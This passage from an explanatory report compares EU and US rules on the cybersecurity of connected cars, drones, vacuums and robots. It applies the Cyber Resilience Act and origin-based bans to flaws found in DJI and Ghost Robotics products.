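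The system has little public track record so far. Jones, who works for the security vendor Tanium, writes that the September deadline "passed quietly". He worries that at many companies the same engineers have to write the 24-hour notice and fix the flaw. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the reporting website as an English-only web form, with no way for a company's software to file reports automatically. A maker that sends its report to the wrong country's team may have to file it again.

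### Cars and machinery

The EU has applied UN Regulation 155 to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of documented processes for finding and handling risks throughout a car's life. An approval authority audits these processes, and a carmaker can't get a model approved for sale without the authority's certificate. The regulation's list of threats includes attacks through the carmaker's servers, which is how Shah and Curry unlocked cars in 2026.

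Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vacuum maker can usually declare that its own product complies, whereas under the car rules a carmaker needs an outside authority's approval before it can sell anything. The car rules are no more exact than the Act about repairs. They require a carmaker's processes to deal with serious flaws within a "reasonable timeframe", but set no fixed time limit against which to judge Volkswagen's 29-month delay with its oldest ID. models.

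The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with injuries. HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026* explains that the control systems of machines, including robots, must not cause a dangerous situation even if a malicious outsider interferes with them. This closes the gap in the safety standards Quarta and colleagues pointed out in 2017. Makers will have to consider interference such as the team's false "motors off" display.

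The two EU laws cover different risks from the same robot. A garden mower that leaks its owner's Wi-Fi password but can't move dangerously would be a problem mainly under the Cyber Resilience Act. A mower that a stranger can drive over a person, as Makris did to Hollister, would be a problem under both laws.

Other laws can apply. Since April 2024, Britain's security rules for connected consumer products have forbidden passwords that are the same on every unit. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, covers personal data that robots collect. IOActive (2026) reports that two of the three consumer robots in the AI-agent study violated the GDPR, for example by sending data without the user's consent, though this is a security firm's judgement and not a regulator's ruling.

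### American restrictions by origin

The United States has no federal law as broad as the Cyber Resilience Act. The strongest US measures on connected machines restrict them based on the maker's or supplier's country of origin.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on connected cars. It bans software for wireless links and automated driving from suppliers that China or Russia owns or controls, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on hardware for wireless links starts with model year 2030. The rule addresses the risk of hostile suppliers rather than ordinary mistakes. It wouldn't have prevented the PerfektBlue flaws in Volkswagen's Bluetooth software, because a German company supplied it.

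Drones face a similar restriction. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve devices with radios before they go on sale, stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones and important drone parts. Models it had already approved could stay on the market. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* traces American concern about DJI to 2017, when the US Army ordered its members to stop using the company's drones and remove its apps. In February 2026, DJI sued over the FCC's decision, arguing that it unfairly limits the company's American business.

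Walking robots may be regulated next. Damion Shelton, co-founder and chairman of Agility Robotics, warned a US Senate subcommittee that strangers could remotely take over a Chinese humanoid, which also continuously sent data to a remote server. He called the appeal of cheap Chinese robots a "siren's call". Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* says that Unitree made the robot and Alias Robotics did the research. Both companies could benefit from such warnings, because Agility makes a competing humanoid, Digit, and Alias Robotics sells robot security.

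The argument for judging a product by its origin is that the maker can change a robot's software after a laboratory has tested it and found nothing wrong. If a government can force the maker to do this, testing the current firmware can't rule it out. A Chinese law of 2017 requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and a maker's update server may reach every unit it has sold. Looking for flaws doesn't help much against this danger, because the maker can send a harmful update without exploiting a flaw.

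This argument is about what a government could do, and nobody has shown that the Chinese state has used a G1 to spy. But waiting for proof would be a poor policy for a military base, because a government with access to the robots would have good reason to save it for a crisis.

The main objection to banning products by country is that origin is a poor guide to ordinary flaws. American companies made the Shark vacuums and the Jeep Cherokee, which both had flaws. Unitree, a Chinese maker, repaired its server flaw within about two months of its discovery, while Ghost Robotics, an American maker, has published no fix for the open administration page on its robot dog. Bans can also protect domestic makers from competition, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger and less reason to improve their own products.

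Both sides are partly right because they are worried about different attackers. Restrictions by origin make sense for armed forces, police and power stations, where a foreign government has a strong motive to attack and the buyer can afford an alternative. They are much harder to justify for a household vacuum, where the attacker is more likely to be a burglar or a bored teenager, who can exploit a missing password check whatever country the vacuum comes from. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring technical security from every maker and keeping some suppliers away from sensitive sites.

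### Two flaws under the rules

DJI's Romo shows what the Cyber Resilience Act would add for an ordinary household product. If a Romo sold in the EU in 2028 had the same flaw, DJI would be responsible even though it is a Chinese company. Its servers would count as part of the product because owners need them to control the vacuum remotely. Letting one customer see another's home would almost certainly breach the duty to keep out unauthorized users. An importer would have to check DJI's paperwork and pass on any flaw it learned about, but it could not be expected to find a missing check on DJI's servers.

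It is less certain that the act would have exposed the flaw before the vacuum went on sale, because DJI could probably have done the Romo's assessment itself. The threat of a fine may persuade makers to test more carefully, but the act doesn't guarantee that an outsider will check the product.

The reporting duty would depend on who had used the flaw. Azdoufal was acting in good faith, so his discovery alone would not count as exploitation. But DJI first said that nearly all the activity came from researchers, with a handful of possible exceptions. If the act had applied then, DJI would have had to assess those exceptions promptly and, if it found reliable evidence that any was a malicious intruder, report the flaw within 24 hours. DJI might also have had to report a severe incident, since a stranger had obtained data from thousands of homes.

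The American measures on drones could keep a Chinese product out of the country, but they would not have addressed the flaw, because they don't require any maker to check which customer owns which device.

It is harder to tell whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers the flaws in the Ghost Robotics Vision 60, because armed forces use the robot. The Act doesn't apply if Ghost Robotics developed it exclusively for defence or national security. That seems doubtful because other security teams also use it, but a version modified only for an army could still be exempt.

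If the act does apply, Ghost Robotics' duties depend on when a robot is sold. For a robot sold in the EU after 11 December 2027, the company could not leave the administration page open to anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi. It would have to repair the flaw without delay and provide the update free of charge. For robots already on patrol, it has to report an attack if it learns of one, but it doesn't have to fix the flaw. Their owners would have to rely on the purchase contract, so an army or security company that wants repairs should have them written into the contract before buying.
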